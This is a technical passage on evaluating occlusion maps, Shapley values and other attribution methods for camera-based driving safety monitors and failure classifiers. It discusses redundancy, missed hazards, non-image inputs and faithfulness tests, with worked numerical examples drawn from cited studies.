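Tabbara and colleagues also trained failure classifiers in CARLA, a traffic simulator, on a task much like the braking-car frame. The ego vehicle has a camera at the windscreen and follows another car. They published no occlusion maps or collision counts for this task. For DINO-CLS, DINO, VC1 and R3M, the classifier's output correlated with the simulator's ground truth at 0.24 to 0.60, compared with 0.79 to 0.93 in CarGoal. The labels may explain some of the gap, if those in CARLA were only yes or no. Even so, the arena results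 are weak evidence about what a filter would respond to in traffic.

### Inputs outside the picture

The CarGoal filters also receive 24 readings about the car's own state, including its angular velocity, and the maps don't cover these. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) show more clearly how much a monitor can learn from such inputs. They trained small monitors to predict when VAD, a network that plans a path from camera images, would be off by more than 2 metres on average.

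Advani and colleagues compared two monitors. The first received 512 numbers from inside the planner, and the second received 24 numbers describing the driving command, the car's state and the planned path. They measured how often each monitor gave a random failure a higher score than a random success, where guessing gives 0.5. The first reached 0.868 and the second 0.924. Adding the 512 internal numbers to the 24 brought no statistically clear improvement.

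The comparison is partly circular because the planned path also determines the error that the monitors predict. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated it with other failures, such as coming too close to another road user or touching the edge of the road. The internal numbers again gave no clear improvement.

They published no heatmaps, but their result affects how a developer should make one. If a monitor receives both the camera image and the planned path, hiding a car in the image can affect the score in two ways. The car is missing from the monitor's input, and if the planner also receives the masked image, it may plan a different path. The developer has to keep the original path to measure only the direct effect, or rerun the planner for every mask to measure the effect on the whole system. She should state which method she used, since the two maps could be very different.

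*Pictura* (2026) provides a useful check for this kind of test, although it concerns driving policies, not monitors. The researchers removed nearby road users from the scene one at a time and recorded the change in the policy's value and in its probability of braking. For a policy that drove by camera alone, both changes shrank as more of the road user was hidden, and reached zero when none of it was visible. A comparison policy with privileged information about the scene still responded to road users that a camera could not have seen.

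A developer can apply this check to a camera monitor in a simulator by removing a pedestrian who is completely hidden behind a van and comparing the scores. If the score changes, either the edit altered something else in the frame or the monitor gets information about the pedestrian from another input.

### A lane-change classifier

An early study found the kind of pattern an engineer would hope to see, but it used gradient saliency instead of occlusion. In *End-to-end Learning of Image based Lane-Change Decision*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2017) trained a network to judge from a rear side camera whether the next lane was blocked or free. The network is close to a monitor because it advises a driver or driving system whether changing lanes is safe but does not make the final decision.

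At least three people labelled each image, and the researchers kept only the 77,273 images on which everyone agreed. They trained the network on motorway images and tested it on 9,079 images of urban roads. It classified 96.98 per cent of the test images correctly, making about 274 errors. Dropping the disputed images probably made the test easier, because they included turns at junctions and vehicles in the middle of a lane change.

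In the published examples, the heatmaps were bright on obstacles when the lane was blocked and on the road surface of the next lane when it was free. Jeong and colleagues concluded that the network behaves like human drivers. But they plotted the size of the gradient, not its sign, so a bright road surface doesn't prove that the visible road caused the "free" output.

An occlusion test would not easily settle this either, because the fill might look like an obstacle in the empty lane. Safe verdicts are generally harder to explain because they can depend on what is missing from the scene.

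Jeong and colleagues made their heatmaps to understand correct decisions, but heatmaps of the errors would have been more informative. Their paper includes one image that the network got wrong, apparently because of shadows cast by a truck and trees, and other errors on images with unfamiliar road markings or a trailer. If a heatmap of the first error had been bright on the shadows, and painting over the shadows had corrected the network's output, they would have had direct evidence of a shortcut.

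### Street photographs with accident labels

Two later studies counted objects rather than discussing single examples. Their classifiers judge street photographs by how many accidents have happened nearby, so an empty street can count as dangerous. Neither classifier monitors the present scene, but the studies' methods for linking heatmaps to objects would work for one that does.

In *Explainable, automated urban interventions to improve pedestrian and vehicle safety*, Bustos, Rhoads and colleagues (2021) used more than a million photographs of Barcelona, Madrid and San Francisco. They labelled a photograph "dangerous" if the city's records showed at least one accident within 50 metres, and "safe" otherwise. They trained two classifiers for each city, one for accidents with pedestrians and one for accidents between vehicles. Their accuracies ranged from 0.74 to 0.82.

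These figures may be too high for new streets. In Barcelona and Madrid, the photographs were about 15 metres apart, and the researchers chose the test photographs at random. Many test photographs therefore had close neighbours in the training data, and both labels were often based on the same accident, so a network could do well by recognising the street.

Bustos and colleagues used Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, to make heatmaps for the "dangerous" class and find out which objects mattered. They used a segmentation network to assign each pixel to one of 19 categories, such as road, person or building. For each category, they compared the heatmap's brightness in high-scoring scenes (above 0.66) and low-scoring scenes (below 0.33) with the average over all scenes.

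In central Barcelona, people stood out in the dangerous scenes for both kinds of accident. A clear view of the sky went with safer scenes for pedestrians. The results for Madrid were similar. In San Francisco, pavements rather than people were the strongest sign of danger to pedestrians. Bustos and colleagues suggest that differences in street layout and walking habits may explain this.

This comparison needs the area correction described earlier. Otherwise, people could stand out in the dangerous scenes just because they fill more of the picture there, even if the network responds to each person the same way.

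A monitor trained on these labels could also learn to detect crowds instead of danger. More pedestrian accidents happen where more people walk, so a photograph with many people is more likely to come from a street with an accident on record. A monitor that learned this would raise alarms for a crowd standing safely on a pavement.

### Blacking out the bright regions

Mishra, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Sensing accident-prone features in urban scenes for proactive driving and accident prevention*, went further and hid the regions that their heatmaps highlighted. They defined hotspots in New York as clusters of at least 50 accidents and collected 5,088 photographs of hotspots and 4,908 of other places. Their best classifier was 92 per cent accurate. Without the attention module they had added, the highest accuracy was 90.5 per cent for New York but only 75.8 per cent on photographs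 of Austin, Texas, which has more open space and greenery.

The researchers drew 70 photographs at random from those the networks had classified as hotspots. They made class activation maps with three methods, blacked out the selected regions and ran the network again. Their preferred combination was SqueezeNet, a small network, with the attention module and Grad-CAM. With this combination, the black regions covered 9.6 per cent of the image on average, and the mean hotspot score fell from 98.1 to 76.8 per cent, still well above the point where the classification would change.

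This is an occlusion test with one mask per photograph, placed using a class activation map. It is better evidence than the heatmaps alone because it measures how masking changes the score. But Mishra and colleagues don't report what happens when black patches of the same size cover other parts of the road, so it isn't clear how much of the 21-point fall comes from hiding the content of the masked regions.

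Another test by Mishra and colleagues gives a reason for doubt. They kept only the highlighted part of each photograph. If the reported figure is an average per photograph, this lowered the score by about 14 points, less than removing the highlighted tenth did. They consider the test unsuitable because the features depend on their context. The result could also mean that the network gives a high hotspot score to a mostly empty image. Running the network on an all-black image would help to distinguish between these explanations.

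Mishra and colleagues report that most highlighted pixels belonged to roads, cars and pavements. This is partly because they discarded highlighted regions in the upper part of each photograph, in order to show drivers only useful warnings. In one example, they removed a highlighted building because a driver could do little with the information. This suits a warning display, but a developer looking for shortcuts needs to see regions like the building.

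The paper's 92 per cent accuracy and its example of a 21.8 per cent relative fall in the score also come from different networks. DenseNet with the attention module was the most accurate, but the preferred heatmaps came from SqueezeNet with the module, which was correct in about 89 per cent of cases. SqueezeNet's heatmaps don't explain DenseNet's classifications, even though both networks were trained on the same photographs.

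### Models that anticipate collisions

Collision anticipation is closer to a driving monitor's job, because the model must predict from video whether an accident is about to happen. *Towards explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for early anticipation of traffic accidents* (2021) compared Grad-CAM maps with where 12 volunteers looked in 100 dashcam videos, half of which showed an accident. This comparison can show whether a map resembles human attention, but not whether removing an object from the scene would change the model's prediction.

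The model in *DRIVE* (2021) produces a saliency map as part of its computation. Its performance fell in both of the paper's tests that intervened on its attention, which is evidence that the model uses the map. The tests don't measure how the prediction changes when a particular car or pedestrian disappears from the video.

The largest recent test of heatmaps for a collision monitor comes from the dashcam company Nexar. In *Beyond the Beep*, Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2026) trained a family of models called BADAS-2.0 on 178,500 labelled videos. Each model uses 16 frames to estimate the probability that the vehicle with the camera will be in a collision. Each heatmap is a 16 by 16 grid of attention weights averaged over several late layers, with the frames closest to the alert counted more heavily.

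Goldshmidt and colleagues checked, in 1,894 clips, whether the map's brightest pixel fell inside a box annotators had drawn around the danger. They measured false alarms on a separate set of 1,344 clips.

| Model | Brightest pixel in the box | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| BADAS-1.0 | 49.8% | 10.9% |
| BADAS-2.0 | 52.4% | 4.6% |
| BADAS-2.0-Flash | 72.1% | 9.7% |
| BADAS-2.0-Flash-Lite | 69.8% | 12.2% |

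The two smaller models, Flash and Flash-Lite, had the best-placed heatmaps, but the full BADAS-2.0 raised the fewest false alarms. It also detected 91.3 per cent of collisions before they happened, compared with 89.9 per cent for Flash and 85.5 per cent for Flash-Lite. A company that chose the monitor with the best-placed heatmaps would therefore have had about twice as many false alarms.

Goldshmidt and colleagues attribute the tighter heatmaps to pretraining on 2.25 million unlabelled driving videos, which the larger models did not have. But they took the attention weights from different layers in different models, so the choice of layers may account for part of the difference.

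The models are also compared with a randomly chosen pixel, which would fall in the box 11.5 per cent of the time. Always choosing the centre of the frame would probably be a harder baseline to beat.

The same 1,894 clips would make a good test of occlusion maps, which, unlike these heatmaps, measure how hiding part of the video changes the collision probability. If the mask is a 40-pixel square that covers the same place in all 16 frames, moving it 20 pixels at a time across a 256 by 256 pixel image takes 121 runs. Flash takes 4.8 milliseconds per run, so one map would take about 0.6 seconds and the whole set about 18 minutes. The developer could then count how often the largest drop in collision probability occurs inside the annotated box.

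### How far to trust picked examples

The table lists how many images or clips support each claim about what these models respond to. It includes the takeover monitors that Kuhn tested on BMW's recordings.

| Model | Heatmap | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filters in CarGoal | Occlusion | Examples in one figure |
| Lane-change classifier | Gradient saliency | Examples in one figure |
| Takeover monitors | Class activation | 4 frames |
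| Accident-hotspot classifiers | Class activation, then black patches | 70 photographs |
| Street-danger classifiers | Grad-CAM++ | Averages over many photographs |
| BADAS-2.0 | Attention | 1,894 clips |

Published examples are especially hard to interpret when the researchers don't explain how they chose them. If a monitor's heatmap covers the real hazard in only 30 per cent of frames, a researcher who makes 20 maps has an 89 per cent chance of finding at least four that cover the hazard and printing those. She may not intend to mislead anyone, since people naturally pick clear examples for a figure.

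Even a small sample of maps is informative if it is drawn at random. If $n$ randomly drawn maps all cover the hazard, then with 95 per cent confidence, the share of all maps that miss it is at most $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. For four maps, this limit is 53 per cent, so the heatmap could still miss the hazard in half of all frames. For 70 maps, it is about 4 per cent. These limits hold only if the frames come from separate scenes.

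A large sample makes a result more precise but doesn't change what was measured. The 72.1 per cent for Flash, based on 1,894 clips, is accurate to within about 2 percentage points, but it still measures where the attention peaks. The results for the street-danger classifiers are based on far more photographs, but the comparison still can't show whether a network responds strongly to people or is shown more of them in dangerous scenes.

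The published maps make it plausible that safety models often respond to vehicles, people and the road surface. None of the six sets of maps in the table shows how often hiding a hazard changes a road-driving monitor's classification. A developer could measure this by running the removal test described earlier, with its control patches, on frames chosen at random before making any maps. The frames should include false alarms and missed dangers.

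## When hiding one region gives the wrong picture

Random sampling and control patches make the removal test fairer, but the test still hides one region at a time and compares the result with the full frame. Hiding a pedestrian can therefore have almost no effect even if she would have been enough to set off the alarm, and no effect at all if the monitor failed to detect her.

### Two hazards that each suffice

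Suppose two pedestrians are crossing in front of the car, and either of them would be enough for an alarm. In a simple model of such a monitor, each pedestrian contributes a strength of 0.9, and the score is

$$f = 1 - (1 - 0.9)(1 - 0.9) = 0.99.$$

Hiding one pedestrian sets her strength to 0 and leaves a score of 0.90, while hiding both lowers the score to 0. The occlusion map therefore shows a fall of only 0.09 over each pedestrian, although together they account for the whole score. A map of verdict flips would be blank at any threshold up to 0.90. Log-odds, which help with saturated scores, raise each fall to 2.40, but they can't show that hiding both pedestrians removes the alarm.

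What the map leaves out is the interaction. If $D(A)$ and $D(B)$ are the falls from hiding each pedestrian alone and $D(AB)$ is the fall from hiding both, the interaction is

$$I = D(AB) - D(A) - D(B) = 0.99 - 0.09 - 0.09 = 0.81.$$

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, optimised two patches on a background of noise until a general image classifier gave the same output for either patch alone as for both together. Hiding one patch then doesn't change the output, so a method that removes one region at a time gives both patches zero importance.

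They ran nine other heatmap methods on such images and measured whether the two patches received credit together. Extremal perturbation, which searches for the smallest region that preserves the output, tended to credit only one patch (a correlation of −0.68). Guided backpropagation, a gradient method, credited both (0.70), but in a separate test it also gave a lot of credit to a patch designed to have no effect. A heatmap that is bright on both pedestrians is weak evidence that the method handles redundancy, because the method may also highlight regions that don't affect the output.

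Redundancy is probably common in traffic. Pedestrians cross in groups, and cars often wait at red lights. Lusvarghi and colleagues described the same problem for two cars approaching a T-junction.

The simplest remedy is to hide objects in pairs as well as one at a time. A frame with 15 road users has 105 pairs, so the test takes 120 runs, or about two seconds at the 16.1 milliseconds per run used earlier. Hiding pairs is not enough for larger groups. With three such pedestrians the score is 0.999, and hiding any two still leaves it at 0.90. The developer should therefore also hide all the pedestrians at once, then all the vehicles.

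### Averaging over the orders of removal

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the score among the regions by averaging the effect of removing each one over every order in which the developer could remove them. With two pedestrians there are two orders. If the developer removes A first, the score drops by 0.09, from 0.99 to 0.90. If the developer removes A second, it drops by 0.90, from 0.90 to 0. A's Shapley value is the average of the two drops, (0.09 + 0.90)/2 = 0.495. B's is the same, and the two values add up to the original score of 0.99.

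For $n$ regions, the value of region $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all regions and $v(S)$ is the score when only the regions in $S$ are visible. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in $S$ are still visible after the removal of $i$. An ordinary occlusion map uses only one term of this sum, the one in which everything else is visible. *Explaining by Removing* points out that this is why it neglects interactions.

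Each region can be visible or hidden, so $n$ regions give $2^n$ versions of the frame to run. Ten regions need 1,024 runs, which take about 16 seconds. Twenty need over a million runs and almost five hours, and thirty would take about 200 days. For comparison, *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) notes that measuring one item by removing it alone takes two runs.

Developers can reduce the computation by using fewer, larger regions. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) lists superpixels, patches, detected objects and outlined objects as possible regions. *ShapBPT* (2026) arranges pixels in a hierarchy of groups and computes an approximation over the groups, because an exact calculation over hundreds or thousands of pixels isn't feasible.

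Another option is to sample orders at random. With 20 regions, 200 random orders need about 4,000 runs, or just over a minute. More thorough sampling can still be slow. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) used 50,000 samples to find key regions for an image classifier and reports about an hour per 1,000 samples, or roughly 50 hours in total. Part of that time goes to estimating how regions interact as well as their separate values.

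Some much faster approximations of Shapley values are less reliable. DeepSHAP, for example, estimates them by passing contributions backwards through the network. A region that never affects the score has a true Shapley value of zero, but when Khakzar and colleagues tested nine methods on a patch designed to have no effect, DeepSHAP did worst.

Shapley values also depend on what fills the hidden regions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the definition of "absent" often the most consequential choice in these methods. The problem can be worse than when hiding a single window, because many combinations hide most of the frame, and a street with 15 of its 20 regions painted grey is unlike anything in the training data.

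### Two features that the monitor needs together

The opposite failure occurs when two objects are dangerous only in combination. Suppose a van is blocking the ego vehicle's lane and an oncoming car occupies the other one. The ego vehicle might pull out around the van, so the monitor gives a score of 0.99 when both are present and 0 if either is missing. Hiding either one therefore lowers the score by 0.99. The two drops add up to 1.98, twice the score they are supposed to explain, and an engineer could easily mistake the van and the car for two separate hazards.

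The table compares this monitor with the one that watches the two pedestrians and with a third that adds 0.495 for each of two objects.

| How the objects affect the score | Score with one object | Score with both | Fall when hiding one | Interaction | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.495 |
| Their effects add up | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
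| Both are needed | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0.495 |

The Shapley values are the same in all three rows, so they correct the misleading size of the falls but don't show how the objects work together. A developer who sees 0.495 twice can't tell whether the alarm would stay on if one object were hidden. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves a similar point with two identical AI models in place of image regions. Each model gets a value of ½, although the other could replace it completely. *MinShap* (2026) argues more generally that a feature can have a positive Shapley value and still be redundant once the others are known.

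*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) cites cases in which an irrelevant feature gets a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. The paper counts a feature as irrelevant if it belongs to none of the minimal sets of features that guarantee the prediction. Because of these cases, an engineer shouldn't use Shapley values alone to rank hazards.

The second and fourth columns of the table distinguish the three cases without any averaging. The fourth comes from ordinary removal, and the second comes from adding one object to an otherwise empty scene, as Lusvarghi and colleagues did to deal with redundancy. Their method can miss danger that arises only when two objects are present together, since the van and the oncoming car would each look harmless on an empty road. A developer who runs both tests can recognise either pattern.

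### Hazards that the monitor missed

Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothes steps off the kerb at night. The monitor gives the frame a score of 0.12 and raises no alarm. When the developer hides the pedestrian, the score stays at 0.12. The pedestrian is therefore as dark on the map as the hedge behind her, and the map doesn't show that the monitor missed her.

Looking through maps won't reveal such failures, so the developer needs a list of hazards from another source, such as a simulator's object positions or human annotations. She can then remove each hazard in turn and note which removals change the score by less than the noise floor.

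In a frame with a score of 0.99, a hazard on this list may be redundant. Redundancy can't explain a score of 0.12, because no other hazard is keeping the score high. The monitor may have missed the pedestrian, or detected her but rated her harmless. Removing her may also have lowered the score while the mask raised it by the same amount, which control patches would help detect.

Editing the pedestrian can separate the first two explanations. If brightening her jacket raises the score to 0.70, the monitor probably had trouble detecting her. If the score stays at 0.12 even when she is bright and large, the monitor has probably not learned to associate a person in that position with danger.

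### What a safe verdict rests on

As with the lane-change classifier, a safe verdict can depend on the absence of an object, and the developer can't test the effect of an absent object by covering it.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, studied this problem in general image classifiers. They say that a network encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the image lowers the output:

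$$f([x, C=1]) < f([x, C=0]),$$

where $C$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not. For example, a classifier may become more confident that a dog is an Irish setter because the photograph doesn't show a spaniel's snout. A heatmap of that photograph can highlight the setter's own snout and feet but has no pixels on which to show the missing one.

To find concepts whose absence supports a class, Hesse and colleagues make heatmaps for "Irish setter" on photographs of other classes. In a photograph of a spaniel, for example, the visible snout gets a negative value. A monitor with a single score needs no new method for this, because an ordinary occlusion map of a critical frame already shows what pushes the score away from safe. Maps from many critical frames suggest what has to be missing for a safe verdict, but they don't show whether the verdict in a particular safe frame would change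 if a pedestrian appeared at a particular kerb.

To answer that, the developer has to add something. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues developed an early version of this test for neural networks in *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018). Their program searches for the smallest addition to an input that changes how the network classifies it, and they call that addition a pertinent negative. For a handwritten 3, the program found a short horizontal line at the top that would turn the digit into a 5.

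Adding pixels works for digits because a black background means that nothing is there. Hesse and colleagues object that black pixels in a natural photograph can be meaningful. In a street scene, it therefore makes more sense to add whole objects than pixels.

### Probing a planner with hypothetical objects

Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, added imaginary objects to find out where an unseen one would change a vehicle's action. They tested planners, which choose the action, rather than monitors. They wanted to save computing time by examining only part of each camera frame in detail.

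Their program first runs a detector on a small copy of the frame, which gives a rough list of objects, and the planner chooses a provisional action from that list. The program then adds a vehicle-sized object at each point of a grid on the ground and checks whether the action would change. The sensitive points form a field,

$$Z(S) = \{\,x : \pi(S \cup \{o_x\}) \neq \pi(S)\,\},$$

where $S$ is the list of detected objects, $\pi$ is the planner and $o_x$ is an imaginary object in state $x$, which includes its position. The program examines this part of the image at higher resolution, along with the detected objects that support the current action. It updates the list and repeats the process until it finds nothing new to check, with a limit of three rounds.

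The main planner was a simple braking controller. It finds the object that requires the hardest braking, then keeps its speed, slows down (if the required deceleration is at least 1.0 m/s²) or brakes hard (at least 3.5 m/s²). Its field is a corridor 2.4 metres wide and up to 80 metres long. At 50 km/h, a car must brake hard for a stationary obstacle within about 28 metres. If the car is already slowing down, only an unseen obstacle within that distance would change its action. Once it is braking hard, the field is empty because no stronger action exists. A developer therefore learns little from adding a hazard to a scene that is already critical, and this test is better suited to safe frames.

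Pham Cong and colleagues compared the resulting actions with those from a detailed scan of the whole frame, on three sets of real driving recordings. In the first row of the table, the rough scan uses the same method of estimating distances as the others.

| | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 | Argoverse-HD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough scan: same action as the detailed scan | 96.5% | 94.7% | 91.4% |
| With probing: same action as the detailed scan | 98.7% | 98.2% | 97.5% |
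| Relevant objects missed by the rough scan, found with probing | 41% | 51% | 75% |

"Relevant" objects are annotated objects that would require braking on their own. The program used about a quarter of the pixels that the detailed scan used. The recovery rates in the last row are low for the first two datasets, where the detailed scan also missed many of the same objects. Probing found 85 to 97 per cent of the objects that the detailed scan detected. When the researchers placed the same image regions at random, they recovered only 8 to 18 per cent of the missed objects. The planner's field was therefore a useful guide to where an undetected hazard might matter. Results were weaker for pedestrians and cyclists, of whom the program found 24 to 45 per cent.

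Pham Cong and colleagues also found evidence that redundancy matters in real scenes. In one test, they rechecked only those detected objects whose individual removal would change the action. This leaves out both objects when either one alone would justify hard braking. The program then corrected 85.6, 89.5 and 88.4 per cent of the rough scan's wrong actions on the three datasets, down from 86.9, 91.7 and 92.0. These differences are small, but on Argoverse-HD the F1 score for braking, which combines missed and false braking, fell from 46.7 to 32.5.

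The planners in this study take a list of objects as input, so an object is added by adding an entry to the list. The test shows where an object would matter if it were on the list, but not whether the camera system would detect it. With an image-based monitor, the developer has to add the object to the image itself, which tests both at once. The cleanest way to do this is to render the scene again in a simulator with the object included.

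For example, she could place a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall in the lane at 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres. With the camera described earlier, the pedestrian would be about 94, 47, 31 and 24 pixels tall. If the score rises by 0.6 at the first two distances and not at all at the others, the safe verdict doesn't rule out a person more than about 20 metres away. She should also place a litter bin of the same size at the same points to check whether the monitor reacts to anything unfamiliar in the lane.

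Adding objects one at a time can also miss combinations. Pham Cong and colleagues prove that their program gives the same action as the detailed scan under certain conditions, one of which is that objects that don't matter individually can't matter together. The braking controller meets this condition, but a learned monitor may well violate it, as with the van and the oncoming car.

### Inputs that the mask can't reach

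A map can also be dark because the score depends mainly on inputs other than the image, such as the car's speed, the route command ("turn left") or the planned path. The monitor may then be working as its designers intended.

Advani and colleagues, whose audit showed how informative such inputs can be, reported their results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of failures detected against the share of successes wrongly flagged as failures, at every threshold. The area is the measure described earlier, the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success.

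The table adds three other kinds of failure to the earlier comparison of two monitors for the planner VAD.

| Failure of the planned path | Internal representation | Car's state, command and path |
|---|---|---|
| Average error above 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 |
| Heading wrong by more than 10° at the end | 0.910 | 0.922 |
| Less than 1 m from another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 |
| Contact with the edge of the road | 0.780 | 0.818 |

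The last two rows are the fairer test because the labels depend on the positions of road users and road edges, which the second monitor never receives. Both monitors do much worse at predicting whether the car will come too close to someone, the failure most like a road hazard.

The second row shows that a monitor can achieve a high AUROC using an input that has little to do with danger in the scene. A monitor that received only the driving command reached an AUROC of 0.795 for heading errors. These errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so the monitor could do well by recognising turns. On strongly curved paths, where most of the errors occur, all the monitors performed close to chance.

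The audited monitors receive features or outputs of a driving model, not the camera frames. The audit also covers only two driving models and only recorded drives. It therefore doesn't show how much a monitor that takes both images and speed would rely on each.

A developer can measure that for her own monitor by keeping the frame $x$ and replacing the other inputs $e$ with values $e_j$ from $m$ other recordings:

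$$D_e = f(x, e) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f(x, e_j).$$

Suppose the score is 0.90, no window lowers it by more than 0.03, and the average score with replaced inputs is 0.35. Then $D_e$ is 0.55, and the dark map reflects reliance on speed, command or path. She should take the replacements from similar scenes, since a speed of zero in a sequence where the road is moving past would be as unnatural as a grey square. She should also replace the inputs both separately and all together, because if they are redundant, replacing only one may not lower the score.

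### Motion and near-identical frames

Masks are also poorly suited to testing how a monitor responds to closing speed, the rate at which the gap to the car ahead shrinks. Masking the car in one frame leaves its motion visible in the others, and masking it in every frame removes the car along with its motion. Neither result shows whether the monitor would react differently to a car that kept its distance.

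Testing whether a monitor uses closing speed requires two sequences that end with the same frame but have different histories. In one, the car ahead stays 20 metres away and is 50 pixels wide throughout. In the other, the gap shrinks from 25 to 20 metres in one second, so the car grows from 40 to 50 pixels. Everything else in the simulator should stay the same, including the ego vehicle's speed. If the monitor gives both sequences the same score, it probably doesn't use closing speed. An occlusion map of the last frame could look the same whether it does or not.

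Hesse and colleagues give a related example with a small network they built by hand. It takes two frames, and one of its outputs rises with motion to the right and falls with motion to the left. On a clip with only motion to the right, ordinary heatmaps showed the moving pixels but didn't show that motion to the left would have lowered the output.

Redundancy is one reason maps can also change abruptly between nearly identical frames. Suppose two pedestrians have strengths of 0.9 and 0.8, which gives a score of 0.98. Hiding the first lowers the score by 0.18, and hiding the second lowers it by 0.08. If the strengths swap in the next frame because one pedestrian has turned slightly, the score is still 0.98, but the brightest spot moves to the other pedestrian. An engineer who saw only one of these maps would single out one pedestrian for no good reason.

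Small shifts of the image can also matter. When Pham Cong and colleagues moved their images by one pixel, the action based on the detailed scan changed in about 1 per cent of frames. Their system combines a detector with a planner, so the rate for a monitor could be quite different. A developer can check a monitor by mapping several neighbouring frames, following each object through them and averaging its values. The developer should also keep the separate values, because an average would hide a real change, such as brake lights coming on.

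### Where and why

Even a stable map that accounts for all these problems shows only where the score depends on the image, not which feature the monitor uses there. If the map is bright over the lead car, the monitor may be responding to the brake lights or to the car's size, colour or position in the lane, since hiding the car removes all of these together.

Changing one property of an object at a time can help show which properties affect the score. Suppose that hiding the lead car lowers the score from 0.82 to 0.31. With the car visible, switching off its brake lights gives 0.78, painting it grey gives 0.81, and moving it from 20 to 40 metres away gives 0.36. The score then depends mostly on how close the car is and hardly at all on whether it is braking. Since a more distant car also looks smaller, the developer would next try a smaller car at 20 metres.

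A developer with access to the network's internals can also test for a named concept. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) uses example images with and without a concept, such as lit brake lights, to find the direction in the network's internal features that separates them. It then measures how the output changes along that direction. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) measures this sensitivity in superpixels, which connects a concept to a place in the image. The result depends on the example images. If most of the frames with lit brake lights also show a car close ahead, the direction will mix the two, and the developer can't tell from the test which one the monitor uses.

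## Testing whether a map is faithful to the monitor

Testing the lead car's brake lights, colour and distance one by one only makes sense if the monitor's output depends on the car, as the map indicates. A map can look sensible, with its brightest region on the nearest vehicle, and still misrepresent what the monitor computes. Conversely, if a monitor relies on cranes, a faithful map is bright over the crane, and an engineer who expects the bright region to mark a hazard may think the map is broken.

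An occlusion map accurately records how much the monitor's score fell when a patch covered each part of the frame. Errors arise when someone concludes from these measurements that a car in the frame mattered most to the alarm, or that the monitor relies on cars. Those conclusions also cover other patch fills, other combinations of hidden regions and other frames, which the developer hasn't tested.

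Researchers who work on driving models often check only whether a map looks sensible. *TuringPAI* (2026) compares two versions of a driving model using Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. One version's maps are more concentrated on key objects and show a pedestrian or cyclist at the front left more clearly. The paper rightly calls this difference qualitative. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) measures how far a driving model's saliency maps overlap with boxes around high-risk objects. This measure is quantitative, but a map still scores higher for agreeing with people. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that if a classifier recognises a car partly by the road under it, a correct map will include the road and score worse when compared with the car's box.

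### Deleting and restoring pixels

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the deletion and insertion tests, which need no human annotations. They used the deletion test to compare RISE with a sliding window. It sets pixels to zero a few at a time, starting with the brightest on the map, until the image is blank. The result is the area under the score curve, which is roughly the average score over all the steps. If the map ranks the important pixels highest, the score falls early and the area is small. The insertion test starts with a blurred image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

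The two tests use different fills for practical reasons. On a flat background, the restored pixels can form a misleading shape, such as an oval that the classifier might mistake for a balloon. Blurring avoids this, but a blurred region often still gives the classifier too much information for the deletion test.

Petsiuk and colleagues tested ordinary occlusion maps, made with a sliding window, on two general image classifiers. For ResNet50, the sliding window scored 0.662 on insertion, compared with 0.677 for Grad-CAM, 0.694 for LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the results of hiding random sets of superpixels) and 0.727 for RISE. For VGG16, the sliding window scored 0.592 and RISE 0.666. The sliding window came last of the four methods on both tests and both networks. Its window covered about 8 per cent of the image, so the map was necessarily coarse.

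Neither test has a fixed pass mark. A deletion score of 0.14 means little by itself, and Valois and colleagues complain that such values are hard to relate to anything visible in the map. A developer needs to compare the score with others, such as those from deleting the same patches in random order and from the model-free control maps described earlier. Before comparing, she should check where the curve ends. If the monitor gives an all-black frame a score of 0.9, every deletion curve ends at 0.9, however good the map is. When the monitor's verdict is "safe", she would delete the regions with the most negative values first and look for a rise in the score.

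The tests can also give conflicting results. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which studied general classifiers, found that sharp maps score better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. It favors deletion because the first steps stay close to the original image, while insertion starts far from it. Later deletion steps produce equally strange images, so the first part of the deletion curve should get the most weight.

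### When the map and the test share a fill

The deletion test hides parts of the image just as occlusion mapping does, so if both use the same fill, the test partly repeats the measurements that produced the map. For example, black patches lowered the score of the toy monitor from the discussion of fills by 0.27 over the bright sign and raised it by 0.06 over the dark car. White patches lowered it by 0.54 over the car and raised it by 0.03 over the sign. Suppose the full frame scores 0.80 and the developer deletes the two regions in the order each map gives.

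| Fill in the deletion test | Map made with black: sign first | Map made with white: car first |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.80, 0.53, 0.59 (average 0.64) | 0.80, 0.86, 0.59 (average 0.75) |
| White | 0.80, 0.83, 0.29 (average 0.64) | 0.80, 0.26, 0.29 (average 0.45) |

Each map does best on the deletion test that uses the fill used to make the map. This always happens when the monitor's score is a sum of separate contributions from each region, because deleting regions in order of how much covering each one lowered the score, largest drop first, gives the lowest possible curve for that fill. In a real monitor the regions interact, so the advantage remains but is no longer guaranteed.

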